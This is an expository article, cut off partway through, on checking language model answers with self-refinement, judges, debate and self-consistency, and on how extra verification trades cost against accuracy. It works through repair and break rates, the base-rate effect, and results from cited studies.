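# When More Checking Lowers Answer Quality: Accuracy and Cost in Language Model Verification

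## How language model answers are checked, and what a check costs

A large language model produces text by predicting it piece by piece, and its wrong answers can read as fluently as its right ones. Many systems that use these models therefore check an answer before using it. The generator is the model that produces the answer, and the verifier is whatever checks it. The verifier can be the same model with a new instruction, another model, a vote among several answers, or an ordinary program such as a test suite.

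Automatic checks are in demand partly because of the volume of output to review. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) wrote that autonomous coding systems quickly produce more code than people can review thoroughly, and proposed automated code review as one practical safeguard. But a verifier also makes mistakes, and it can cost many times as much as the answer it checks.

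### The common verifiers

Self-refinement needs only one model. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual loop. The model writes an answer, then receives the question and the answer with an instruction to give specific feedback. It then receives the whole history and writes a new version. The loop ends when the feedback indicates that no changes are needed, or after a fixed number of rounds. Madaan and colleagues allowed up to four rounds and mainly used GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4.

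In a common variant, a stronger model gives the feedback. In *Sherlock*, a system for checking the steps of multi-step AI workflows, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) told the critic to point out faults but not to supply a corrected answer, so the generator still had to make the correction. Developers can also train a model specifically to criticize answers. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, describes a GPT-4-based critic trained largely on code into which contractors had inserted bugs. The critic writes comments, each attached to a quoted part of the answer. It caught more of the inserted bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that did not exist.

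In self-consistency, the system samples several answers to the same question, discards the reasoning and returns the most common final answer, without critiquing any of them. Wang, Wei and colleagues introduced the method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), drawing 40 samples per question. They argued that different correct lines of reasoning lead to the same answer, while faulty ones tend to lead to different answers. Numbers and multiple-choice letters can be counted directly, but prose and code require a way to decide which answers count as the same.

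A judge is a language model that gives a verdict or a score. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three forms: the judge compares two answers, grades a single answer, or grades with the help of a reference solution. Comparison is subject to position bias. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two deliberately similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in only 65% of cases. They proposed calling the judge twice, once in each order, and declaring a winner only if both verdicts agreed, which doubles the cost. A panel combines the verdicts of several judges on one answer.

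In debate, the models that generate the answers also check them. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, had several copies of a model answer independently, then showed each copy the others' answers and asked it to update its own. They mostly ran three copies for two rounds to limit computation. The copies usually converge, but a system needs a rule for choosing an answer when they do not. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, ended debates with a majority vote, and Ro and colleagues ended them with a judge.

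Code can also be checked by running it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) separates feedback from a tool, such as a test suite or calculator, from feedback that a model writes. Where no tests exist, a model can write them. In *CodeT*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) had one model write both the candidate programs and the tests, ran every program on every test, and grouped the programs that passed exactly the same tests. A group's score is the number of programs in it multiplied by the number of tests they pass, so two programs that pass the same three tests (score 6) beat a lone program that passes four (score 4). The system submits a program from the top group. This method relies on wrong programs rarely agreeing by chance, and it would fail if the same misreading of the problem recurred in both the programs and the tests.

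A program that checks answers can also fail to return a verdict. *VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark for verifiers that models write as code, counts a time-out, a crash or malformed output as no valid decision, separate from pass and fail.

### What the system does with a verdict

The mildest action a system can take on a verdict is to withhold the answer. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, tested this on simulated retail customer service, where an agent's own model read up to eight final messages and decided whether to release the result. It rejected 83 of 137 wrong outcomes and 16 of 92 correct ones. Because the check came after the work was over, it made no correct outcome wrong, but it also could not reverse a refund that the agent had already issued. Whether withholding counts as harm depends on the use. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), for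 example, scores an abstention as a failure.

Instead of returning no answer, the system can sample again until the verifier accepts something, or choose another answer from a pool it already has. Choosing from a pool limits both the benefit and the damage. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) drew four answers per question from small open-weight models and called a verifier only when the answers disagreed. If no candidate passed, the majority answer stood. Such a system never changes a unanimous answer, and it can improve accuracy only where the majority is wrong and another candidate is right. The largest possible gain was 6 percentage points on GSM8K (grade-school word problems), 12 on MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and 18 on JEEBench, a harder set.

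When a model revises, it writes new text, which may contain an answer or an error that was in none of the earlier samples. Ro and colleagues report that a system got 65.8% right on a tool-calling benchmark without a check. Accuracy fell to 39.7% when a judge model read several sampled answers and wrote out a majority answer in its own words, but rose to 71.4% when the same judge only selected the existing answer closest to the majority. Ro and colleagues attribute the gap to the judge's specialised training, which made it prone to ignore formatting rules when it had to write.

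Interrupting an agent in the middle of a task is even riskier. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic to predict failure. When it compared a failing run with a successful one, it ranked the failing run as riskier about 94% of the time. When the critic raised an alarm, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On a question-answering benchmark, these interruptions lowered MiniMax-M2.1's success rate by at least 25 points in every variant, and GLM-4.7's by between zero and about 4 points. The models differed in how often they recovered from an interruption and how often one derailed them, which the repair rate and break rate measure.

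### What "more checking" means, and what it costs

A system can check more by using a more expensive verifier (such as a larger model), calling the same judge repeatedly, adding judges to a panel, or running more rounds of feedback or debate. It can also require a higher score for an answer to pass. This stricter threshold doesn't raise the cost of each verdict, but it produces more rejections, and each rejection may trigger further work that costs money. Drawing more candidate answers is a form of checking under self-consistency, because the samples serve as the verifier. With a separate judge, extra samples are often counted as checking too, but they only give the judge more to choose from and don't improve its verdicts.

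Counting calls to a model is the easiest way to measure how much computation a method uses, but calls differ in length. Mirzaei therefore counted every token (a word or piece of a word) that a method generated per question, including critiques that users don't see. The table gives the counts for Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, on GSM8K.

| Method | Model calls | Tokens generated | Multiple of one answer |
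|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, no check | 1 | 295 | 1.0 |
| Self-refinement, three rounds | 7 | 1,436 | 4.9 |
| Eight answers, model picks one | 9 | 2,404 | 8.1 |
| Debate, three copies, two rounds | 9 | 2,681 | 9.1 |
| Self-consistency, sixteen answers | 16 | 4,799 | 16.3 |

Counting only generated tokens understates the compute used by methods that reread a lot. A model that picks among eight solutions must first read all eight, and Mirzaei found that models using this method read 1.25 to 1.42 tokens for each one they wrote, compared with 0.22 to 0.37 for plain repeated sampling.

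Ro and colleagues added the fees for commercial models to the cost of renting processors for open ones, and found that using a single verifier on a single output could multiply the monetary cost by up to 53.2 and the delay by up to 28.9. Those multiples are large partly because the unchecked answer was cheap. The retail check that Zhang and colleagues ran cost less than one cent per episode, and it came at the end of a long exchange that had already used many calls. Writing tests also adds to the cost. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026), which used *CodeT*'s method as a baseline, took 100 test-writing samples per problem on a set of short Python exercises but reduced this to 20 on longer problems because of the expense.

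Sixteen independent samples can run at the same time if the hardware allows, but each round of self-refinement has to wait for the one before. The most expensive method in the table could therefore be among the quickest to finish. Model size also affects computation, price and delay differently. Iyengar estimates each by multiplying a sample's token count by the model's parameter count raised to a power: 1 for computation, about 0.7 for typical market prices and about 0.5 for delay. By that rule, a model of 70 billion parameters uses 8.75 times as much computation per token as one of 8 billion, at about 4.6 times the price and with about 3 times the delay.

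Spending more on checks does not always raise accuracy. In an invented example, a system is right 80% of the time with no check, 84% with one judge, 86% with three, 83% with five and 78% with nine. The relation is non-monotonic, meaning that accuracy does not move in only one direction as judges are added, and with nine judges it is lower than with no check. If accuracy had levelled off at 86%, the example would show only diminishing returns. Ro and colleagues also report a non-monotonic relation between cost and accuracy, but they compare different verifiers by price, whereas only the number of judges varies in this example. A dip in their results therefore does not necessarily mean that more of the same check lowers accuracy.

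### Acceptance rates, precision and false alarms

Two rates describe a verifier that either accepts or rejects answers. The true-accept rate, τ, is the share of correct answers it accepts, and the false-accept rate, f, is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Neither rate is fixed for a given model. Zheng and colleagues ran a very small test with ten mathematics questions in two orders each. GPT-4 passed wrong answers as correct in 14 of 20 trials with the default prompt, in 6 when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and in 3 when it included a reference solution.

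What a user of accepted answers cares about is precision, the share of them that are correct. If the generator is right with probability p, then

precision = pτ / (pτ + (1 − p)f).

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) defines verifier gain as this precision minus p, the generator's accuracy without a verifier. The gain is positive exactly when τ exceeds f (for p strictly between 0 and 1). A verifier that accepts every answer has τ = f = 1, so its gain is zero. ChatGPT came close to accepting every answer in the mathematics tests of Madaan and colleagues. Its feedback was that everything looked good in 94% of cases, but only about 75% of its initial answers were right. On those figures, it accepted at least three quarters of its wrong answers.

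Lu and colleagues present verifier gain as the most a system can gain by sampling until the verifier accepts. This limit overstates the possible gain when questions differ in difficulty. For example, if a generator always solves 900 of 1,000 questions and never solves the other 100, resampling cannot raise its accuracy above 90%, even though the answers accepted on a first pass may be correct far more than 90% of the time.

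Suppose a generator produces 1,000 answers, of which 900 are correct, and a verifier accepts 90% of the correct answers and rejects 90% of the wrong ones (τ = 0.9, f = 0.1). The verifier accepts 810 correct answers and 10 wrong ones, a precision of 98.8%, which is 8.8 points above the generator's accuracy of 90%. It flags the other 180 answers, but 90 of those are correct, so half of its flags are wrong even though it judges 90% of all answers correctly. The next table uses the same verifier with different generators.

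| Correct answers per 1,000 | Correct answers flagged | Wrong answers flagged | False share of alarms | Precision | Verifier gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 450 | 10% | 90.0% | 40.0 |
| 900 | 90 | 90 | 50% | 98.8% | 8.8 |
| 980 | 98 | 18 | 84% | 99.8% | 1.8 |

As the generator improves, there are fewer errors to find and more correct answers to flag by mistake. Psychologists call the neglect of this effect the base-rate fallacy, a term that *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) traces to Bar-Hillel's work of 1980. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that detect fabricated citations, puts a realistic rate of fabrication at about 2%. At that rate, the best tools find one real fabrication for every 6 to 10 flags, and the tools that flag too readily find fewer than one in 35. In contrast, about 60% of the outcomes that Zhang and colleagues' retail verifier checked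 were wrong, so only 16 of its 99 rejections were mistaken. If the verifier rejected wrong and correct outcomes at the same rates as before, but the generator were right 90% of the time, more than 70% of the rejections would be mistaken.

The effect of those false alarms depends on what the system does with flagged answers. If the system in the worked example withholds them all, users receive 810 correct answers instead of 900, and the score falls by 9 points if abstentions count as failures, even though precision is nearly perfect. If it revises them all, it may fix some of the 90 wrong answers but also risks spoiling 90 correct ones. If revision corrects 40% of the wrong answers and spoils 40% of the correct ones, the net effect is zero. With the weaker generator in the first row of the table, the same revisions would add 160 correct answers per 1,000. A real detector can have a larger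 share of false alarms than the one in two assumed here. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) reports that only 28% of one stage's alarms on claims about formation energy were correct.

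## What costlier verification buys

A developer can spend more on verification by choosing a more elaborate method, a larger model, longer reasoning or more outside lookups. These choices affect accuracy differently, and a comparison that changes several at once cannot show which one helped or hurt.

### Five methods at different prices

Ro and colleagues compared self-refinement, refinement with a stronger critic, self-consistency, a judge and debate. Llama-3.1-8B wrote the original answers throughout, and the stronger critic was Llama-3.3-70B. A second small model supplied competing answers for the judge and the debate. The judge was an 8-billion-parameter model trained for evaluation. The eight benchmarks covered instruction-following (which here included answering questions about a text), mathematics, coding and tool use.

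All of these models were open, so the cost was the rent for the processors that ran them. This cost rises with the number of tokens and processors a model uses and falls as the model runs faster. The 70B critic ran on four processors and the generator on two. The largest increase in cost (53.2-fold) was on coding and the largest increase in delay (28.9-fold) was on instruction-following, so the two figures come from different runs. In a workflow that checks several steps, each check adds to the cost.

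Costlier methods were not reliably more accurate. Some cost at least as much as others but improved accuracy only marginally, and some checks made answers less accurate than leaving them unchecked. When Ro and colleagues scored each method by its accuracy gain minus a penalty for cost, the best method differed even between tasks in the same category.

They attribute the losses to redundant checks that introduce inconsistencies or conflicting judgments. This is plausible, but they did not isolate this cause, because the five methods also differ in their models, prompts and ways of reaching a final answer. A critic that flags correct answers as wrong would produce the same losses. So would a judge that fails to follow the required format when writing the final answer, which happened when they compared written and selected majority answers.

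Ro and colleagues also counted how often the output after checking matched the original. The match rate was commonly above 60 to 80% on instruction-following, coding and mathematics. It varied most on tool use, where some verifiers kept only 10 to 13% of the original outputs. The two refinement methods rewrote more than the others on coding and tool tasks.

The match rate limits how much a check can change accuracy, because accuracy can change only on the answers that change. If 80 of 100 answers stay the same, accuracy can move by at most 20 points, and only if all 20 changes repair wrong answers or all 20 break correct ones. If 12 changes repair a wrong answer and 8 break a correct one, the system gains 4 points after checking all 100 answers. At a match rate of 10%, the verifier could break nearly every correct answer, although a rewritten tool call may be just as correct as the first.

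### When checking leaves no room for the answer

Those verifiers could use as many tokens as they needed. Under a fixed limit, the tokens a system uses for planning and checking leave fewer for the answer.

Nolasque, Grey and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Costs Tokens*, measured this effect with GPT-5.4 mini on 1,000 questions about financial reports that each required at least two arithmetic operations. They compared two systems at 14 limits between 250 and 42,000 tokens, counting an input token as about a sixth of an output token to reflect their prices. One system retrieved passages from the evidence and made a single call for an answer. The other first asked the model to plan the search, then generated an answer and used fixed rules to test whether the cited evidence existed, the arithmetic produced the stated number, and the units and period were right. The rules did not use the correct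 answer. At higher limits, this system could also generate more candidate answers and try to repair them.

At 250 and 500 tokens, neither system answered anything correctly. At 1,000 tokens, the single call got 18% right and the verified system got 0.1%. At 1,500 tokens, the verified system did better, with 24% against 20.6% for the single call. At 42,000 tokens, the verified system got about 44% and the single call about 40%.

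The reversal follows from how the budget worked. Before each call, the program added the number of tokens in the prompt to the maximum length of the reply, and blocked the call if the total exceeded the remaining budget. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the verified system made its planning call and then almost never had enough tokens left for the call to produce an answer. It averaged 1.01 calls and 0.01 candidate answers per question, and a missing answer counted as wrong. The near-zero score therefore doesn't show that the checks were bad, because there were almost no answers to check.

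The system with planning and checking led by 3.4 points at 1,500 tokens, probably because its planned search found better evidence. This lead does not show that the checks were good. At that limit the system could produce only one candidate and could not repair it, so a rejection could lose an answer but never improve one. From 3,000 tokens upward it could try a second candidate or a repair, yet its lead stayed between 3 and 5 points. Checking may have contributed there, but Nolasque and colleagues did not test the planner and the checker separately. The single-call system gained about 22 points between 1,000 and 42,000 tokens without any checking, because a larger budget let it read more of the retrieved text.

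A judge can also run out of tokens. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) examines judges that look for missing information in AI-written clinical notes. An automatic search for better judging prompts had tested every candidate with no reasoning and a 1,024-token cap on the reply, so a prompt could fail because the judge had too little space to follow it. One selected prompt scored 0.546 on 151 held-out pairs under that setup, and 0.669 with high reasoning effort and a 12,000-token cap. The 95% interval for the gain was 0.059 to 0.189, so the extra computation clearly helped in this case.

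When an agent works in many steps, checking can offset part of its cost by shortening the run. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) reports that checking every step of a coding agent cost 3.0 to 3.9 times as much as an unchecked run when the agent's own model did the checking, and 2.1 to 2.3 times as much with Qwen3.5-4B, a small local model. Checking fewer steps costs less. With the verifier called at about 15% of steps, self-checking would break even if it shortened the run by 22%, but the largest reductions observed were 17% for one agent model and 19% for another. A verifier that added no fees would break even at 10%.

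### More lookups and more false alarms

Outside information can give a verifier more reasons to reject a correct answer, even though it should improve the check. *HALLMARK* shows this for citations. Its main comparison uses 1,119 references, 606 of which are invented or have wrong details. The costs below are estimates from list prices, and the figure for Gemini 2.5 Flash is a lower bound because it excludes reasoning tokens.

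| Verifier | Cost per 1,000 references | Faulty references detected | Valid references flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | $0.17 | 61.4% | 14.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | $0.17 | 86.0% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $0.38 | 50.0% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | $1.55 | 83.7% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $5.00 | 90.6% | 15.4% |
| GPT-5.1 with database lookups | $5.61 | 96.7% | 47.8% |

A higher price did not reliably mean fewer false alarms. Two models at the same price flagged 14.6% and 53.3% of valid references, and Opus 4.7, at nearly 30 times that price, did no better than the model that flagged 14.6%. Opus did catch more faulty references, finding 90.6% of them to Llama's 61.4%. The false-alarm rates are not very stable, however. Opus 4.7 flagged 7.2% of valid references in a run in May 2026 and 15.4% in September.

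The agentic variants, in which the model could make up to five lookups per reference, cost two to five times as much as a single call. *HALLMARK* concludes that the gains are too small for the expense. Whether that is right depends on how much harm a missed fabrication does, since the share of fabrications GPT-5.1 missed fell from 16.3% to 3.3%. But its false alarms also rose, and when faulty references are rare, most of the references a human has to review are false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse on false alarms, flagging 12.7% of valid references on its own and 43.1% when it could call a citation-checking tool.

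This happened because the models tended to flag a reference as soon as one database returned no match, although every database lacks some real papers. If three databases each independently lacked 20% of real papers, this rule would flag 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of real papers. A rule that required no match in all three would flag 0.2³, or 0.8%.

*HALLMARK* tests the two rules with a simple program in place of the model. Flagging a reference when any of the three databases had no match raised false alarms on 72.9% of valid references. Flagging only when all three had no match lowered this to 4.9%, but detection also fell, from 83.5% to 25.1%, because a reference to a real paper with the wrong venue still matches by title. Both rules used the same lookups at the same cost, so the difference comes entirely from how the verifier combined the results.

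A cheaper arrangement did much better. A rule-based program, bibtex-updater, settled 882 of the 1,119 references and passed only the remaining 237 to a model that could look references up. With Sonnet 4.6, the combination detected 99.0% of the faulty references and flagged 3.7% of the valid ones. The same people developed the program and the benchmark, and they treat this result as an upper bound on what others should expect.

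A costly verifier can also differ from a cheap one mainly in how strict it is. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) examines whether a cited source supports the claim, which is harder to check than whether the source exists. At its default setting, GPT-4o accepted only 46% of the supported citations, while a local model with 3 billion parameters accepted 90%. The comparison then separated skill from strictness by measuring how often each model scored a supported citation above an unsupported one, which doesn't depend on the threshold. GPT-4o scored 0.87 and the small model 0.88 on 208 examples, a difference well within the margin of error. GPT-4o is an old model, but the same comparison can be made between any two verifiers. A developer who compares only default settings may pay more for a stricter threshold that could have been set on the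 cheaper model for free.

### Longer reasoning

Many models let the user choose how much they reason before they answer. The first increase in reasoning can improve accuracy far more than further increases. In *PlaylistEval* (2026), a benchmark for judges of very long videos, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite was right 51.7% of the time on its minimal reasoning setting and 59.2% on the low setting, while the cost of the whole test rose from $8.26 to $8.79. The high setting cost $9.50 and reached 59.7%.

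Spending more on other parts of the same judge improved accuracy only slightly. Showing it each frame in more detail roughly doubled the cost and raised accuracy by 1.3 points. Playing the audio at double speed cut the cost by a quarter and raised accuracy by 1.6 points. *PlaylistEval* attributes the judge's errors mainly to failing to find the relevant evidence in the video, which sharper frames do not solve.

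Whether reasoning helps a judge also depends on the task. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters pick the better of two answers on three benchmarks, with reasoning switched on and off. Comparing each model with itself isolates the effect of reasoning far better than comparing different methods. The gains relative to cost were largest in mathematics and coding. On safety and knowledge questions, the gains were small and accuracy sometimes fell.

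Individual cases suggest why. Reasoning helped where the judge had to work through intermediate steps or reconcile several criteria. Where the better answer was obvious, the judge mostly reached the verdict it would have given without reasoning. In some cases the judge widened the question, brought in irrelevant considerations, and reached a worse verdict. These examples were selected, so they do not show how often each pattern occurs.

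Raising a generator's reasoning effort differs from adding verification, because the generator may reconsider its answer along the way but no verifier accepts or rejects it. FutureSearch's *Higher effort settings in LLMs can reduce accuracy* compares reasoning effort settings on more than 150 web research tasks. Between low and high effort, GPT-5's score fell from 49.6% to 48.1% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 49.9% to 47.9%. Claude 4.5 Opus's score stayed level, and Claude 4.6 Opus's rose from 53.1% to 55.0% at more than twice the cost. With so few tasks, differences of this size could be chance.

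### Larger judges and more thorough ones

Larger verifiers often give higher accuracy, most visibly among small models. *AgentV-RL* (2026) tested verifiers that helped choose among 128 candidate solutions to competition mathematics problems. Accuracy was 62.2% with a verifier of 0.6 billion parameters, 68.0% with 1.7 billion and 79.0% with 4 billion.

Results differ for more expensive verification. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, had open-weight and leading commercial models grade Olympiad proofs that human experts had already graded. Each model also received a reference solution. The table shows how often the models agreed with the experts on whether a proof should pass, for a sample of 200 proofs.

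| Judge | Agreement with humans | Cost for 200 proofs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | $0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | $32.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high reasoning | 84.0% | $28.61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, default reasoning | 84.0% | $7.07 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.5% | $0.71 |
| Failing every proof | 71.5% | $0.00 |

The order of the top judges means little, because GPT-OSS-120B's result was the best of four runs that averaged 85.1%, and it fell behind DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the full set of 1,000 proofs. The sample does support the weaker conclusion that the two best cheap judges were at most 5 points worse than the commercial ones. Gemini's high reasoning setting cost four times as much and did not improve its results, whereas GPT-OSS-120B benefited greatly from more reasoning. The commercial models' one advantage was that their scores followed the humans'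 finer grades more closely, which did not matter for pass or fail decisions.

More expensive judges are more accurate when they have no reference solution. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four smaller open models on three sets of proofs. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models were also less likely to return the same verdict when asked three times.

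Most of that gap came from accepting bad proofs. The smaller models' false-accept rates were on average 13.3 points higher, while the rates at which they rejected correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points. Sometimes a small judge repeated the flawed argument and approved it, and sometimes it filled in a missing step without reporting that the step was missing. A reference solution may protect against both errors by showing the judge what a complete argument looks like. Grayzel suggests that it saves the judge work. The two studies also differ in their models and pass marks, so the comparison does not prove this.

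The wording of the prompt mattered more than the size of the model. A strict prompt that required step-by-step grading made judges reject many correct proofs and cut GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3%. Naik and colleagues then called a small model 12 times per proof, five times with a general prompt and seven times with prompts that each targeted a particular kind of fault, and accepted the proof if at least eight verdicts were favourable. On one of the three sets, this raised Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2%, above the commercial models. At the prices Grayzel paid, 12 calls to GPT-OSS-120B would cost about two cents, compared with three and a half cents for one call to Gemini 3.1 Pro at its default setting, assuming calls of similar length.

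Other methods use the extra calls to check smaller parts of the same problem. *FineVerify* (2026) splits the check of a search agent's answer into sub-questions, which improved accuracy on four benchmarks with both models tested. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) also reports better selection among candidates when the verifier scores separate criteria, uses a finer scale and repeats its evaluation.

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to long proofs. A model first rewrites the proof as a series of blocks, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. It then checks each block separately, taking as given the earlier results the block relies on. The rationale is that models judge short passages more reliably than long ones. A final call discards trivial objections, so a proof of 20 blocks takes at least 22 calls,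 while a judge that reads the whole proof at once needs one.

The benefit of the extra calls depended on the material. On competition proofs, with GPT-5.4 mini as the checker, both methods found around 90% of the faulty steps, but the block method reported fewer false positives. On 100 research papers containing 109 errors that their authors later acknowledged, it also found more of the real errors.

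Repeating the whole-proof check, which takes less compute, did not make it match the block method. Barkallah and colleagues ran each method several times and rejected a proof if any run found a fault. Under that rule, extra runs can only add objections, so they tend to catch more real errors but also raise more false ones. At any share of false objections, the block method found more of the real errors.

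## Revising an answer after a check

An objection changes an answer only if the generator acts on it. Whether revision raises accuracy depends on how often it corrects wrong answers, how often it makes correct ones wrong, and what share of answers were correct to begin with.

### The break-even accuracy

The repair rate, r, is the share of initially wrong answers that end up correct after checking. The break rate, b, is the share of initially correct answers that end up wrong. If a share A of the answers is correct at the start, the correct answers that survive make up A(1 − b) of the total and the repaired ones add (1 − A)r. Accuracy after one round is therefore

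A(1 − b) + (1 − A)r.

Let A be the accuracy before revision, r the fraction of wrong answers that revision corrects, and b the fraction of correct answers that it makes wrong. Revision adds (1 − A)r to accuracy and subtracts Ab, so it helps only if A is below r / (r + b), the break-even accuracy.

If revision repairs 20% of wrong answers (r = 0.20) and breaks 5% of correct ones (b = 0.05), the break-even accuracy is 0.80. A system that starts at 0.60 rises to 0.65, but one that starts at 0.90 falls to 0.875. The second system loses accuracy even though the repair rate is four times the break rate, because it starts with nine correct answers for every wrong one.

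If the rates stay constant, a second round takes the weaker system from 0.65 to about 0.69 and the stronger one from 0.875 to 0.856. Each round multiplies the distance from break-even by 1 − r − b, here 0.75, so both systems approach 0.80 and neither crosses it. Chance aside, accuracy that first rises and then falls means that the rates changed between rounds. (If r and b added up to more than 1, accuracy would swing back and forth across the break-even point, but measured rates are far lower.)

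The rates could easily change, because the first round tends to repair the easiest errors. If the weaker system reaches 0.65 and the repair rate then drops to 0.05, with the break rate still at 0.05, the break-even accuracy becomes 0.50 and the second round lowers accuracy to 0.635.

The repair rate is the share of wrong answers that the verifier rejects (1 − f) multiplied by the share of those that the generator then corrects. The break rate is the share of correct answers that the verifier rejects (1 − τ) multiplied by the share of those that the generator then makes wrong. Even a verifier that accepts most correct answers and few wrong ones can therefore lead to few repairs if the generator cannot find better answers.

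### Early results and measured rates

The first studies of self-correction in reasoning were discouraging. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2024) found that models without outside feedback did not improve their reasoning by reviewing it and often made it worse. Tyen et al. (2024) found that models struggled to locate a faulty step but could correct it once told where it was. Both studies used models that are now old, and later work separately counts the wrong answers that revision corrects and the correct answers it makes wrong.

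In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 100 olympiad problems with numeric answers, and it solved 52. Flash-Lite itself, gpt-oss-20b and Llama-3.1-8B then each reviewed all 100 solutions. When a reviewer rejected a solution, Flash-Lite read the critique and revised the solution once.

Li, Wu and Boulet (2026), in *A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm*, compared two methods using GPT-3.5 on GSM-Hard, a harder version of GSM8K on which the model got about 41% right without a check. The first, Self-Train CoT, prompts the model to think further when it seems uncertain. The second, their own, retrieves notes on similar past mistakes, uses them to judge the answer, and writes a new answer from scratch if the first one fails.

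*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models of 3 to 120 billion parameters on mathematics, science and commonsense questions. The model checks its own solution, identifies the first faulty step and writes a new continuation from the step before it.

| Method | Generator and questions | Repair rate | Break rate | Break-even accuracy |
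|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, olympiad problems | 18.8% | 5.8% | 76% |
| Review by gpt-oss-20b | Same | 25.0% | 0% | 100% |
| Review by Llama-3.1-8B | Same | 0% | 0% | None |
| Self-Train CoT, four rounds | GPT-3.5, GSM-Hard | 8.8% | 14.0% | 39% |
| Regeneration with notes | GPT-3.5, GSM-Hard | 38.6% | 4.5% | 90% |
| Restart before the first error | Eight open models, six benchmarks | 10.8% | 3.9% | 73% |

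On GSM-Hard, the formula predicts a final accuracy of about 41% for Self-Train CoT and 62% for regeneration. The reported figures are 39.6% and 64.0%. Slight differences in the first answers between runs could explain the gaps.

The break-even figures describe these generators on these questions and cannot safely be applied to others. A stronger generator makes fewer errors, but the remaining ones are probably harder to repair, which lowers r and therefore the break-even accuracy. The last row pools models of very different ability, so its 73% may fit none of them. The 100% for gpt-oss-20b rests on 52 correct answers, none of which broke. If the true break rate were 5%, there would still be about a 7% chance of seeing no breaks among 52 answers, and the break-even accuracy would be 83%.

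### Reviewers that reject correct answers

In Tanveer's experiment, Flash-Lite was the best of the three reviewers at detecting errors. It rejected 41 of its 48 wrong solutions, against 27 for gpt-oss-20b. But it also rejected 18 of its 52 correct solutions, while gpt-oss-20b rejected only one.

Three of those 18 mistaken rejections changed the answer, each time from correct to incorrect. In one, Flash-Lite had correctly counted 17 circles in a geometry problem. As reviewer, it rejected this count because the 17 sets of points might not produce 17 distinct circles, and cited the nine-point circle, which passes through nine notable points of any triangle. As generator, it then revised the answer to 7 based on that objection.

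In the other 15 cases, Flash-Lite returned the same correct answer despite the critique. If it had broken all 18, its final score would have been 43 out of 100 instead of 58, below the 52 it achieved without review. The low break rate of self-review therefore came from the generator keeping its correct answers after wrong critiques, not from the quality of the reviews.

This resistance was selective. Flash-Lite changed 32 of the 41 wrong answers it had rejected but only 3 of the 18 correct ones, perhaps because a model that can solve a problem tends to reach the same answer again. Without this selectivity, acting on more objections would not change a generator's break-even accuracy, because doubling the share it acts on would double both r and b and leave r / (r + b) the same.

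Self-review raised accuracy by 6 points, which could be chance with 100 problems. The 12-point gain from review by gpt-oss-20b is much less likely to be chance, although the difference between the two reviewers could be. Llama-3.1-8B, which could solve almost none of the problems itself, rejected two wrong solutions and changed no answers, while doubling the number of tokens. It approved one solution whose answer was 6 when the correct answer was 133.

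The set-up probably made the reviewers perform worse. They saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, because longer inputs had exceeded a provider's rate limit. Even with the shorter inputs, 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews failed. Tanveer counted these as acceptances, so the model's true detection rate may be higher.

### Correct criticism that goes unused

A generator that resists mistaken objections may also ignore valid ones. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (*Precise but Uncoupled*, 2026) measured both tendencies on 4,181 olympiad-level problems, using copies of gpt-oss-120b. In one design, a planner broke the problem down, an executor solved it and a reviewer sent comments back to the executor. In the other, three copies discussed a shared answer and all had to approve it.

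| | Pipeline with reviewer | Shared discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that pointed to a real error | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Valid criticism that changed the next answer | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Valid criticism that led to a repair | 5.1% | 28.6% |
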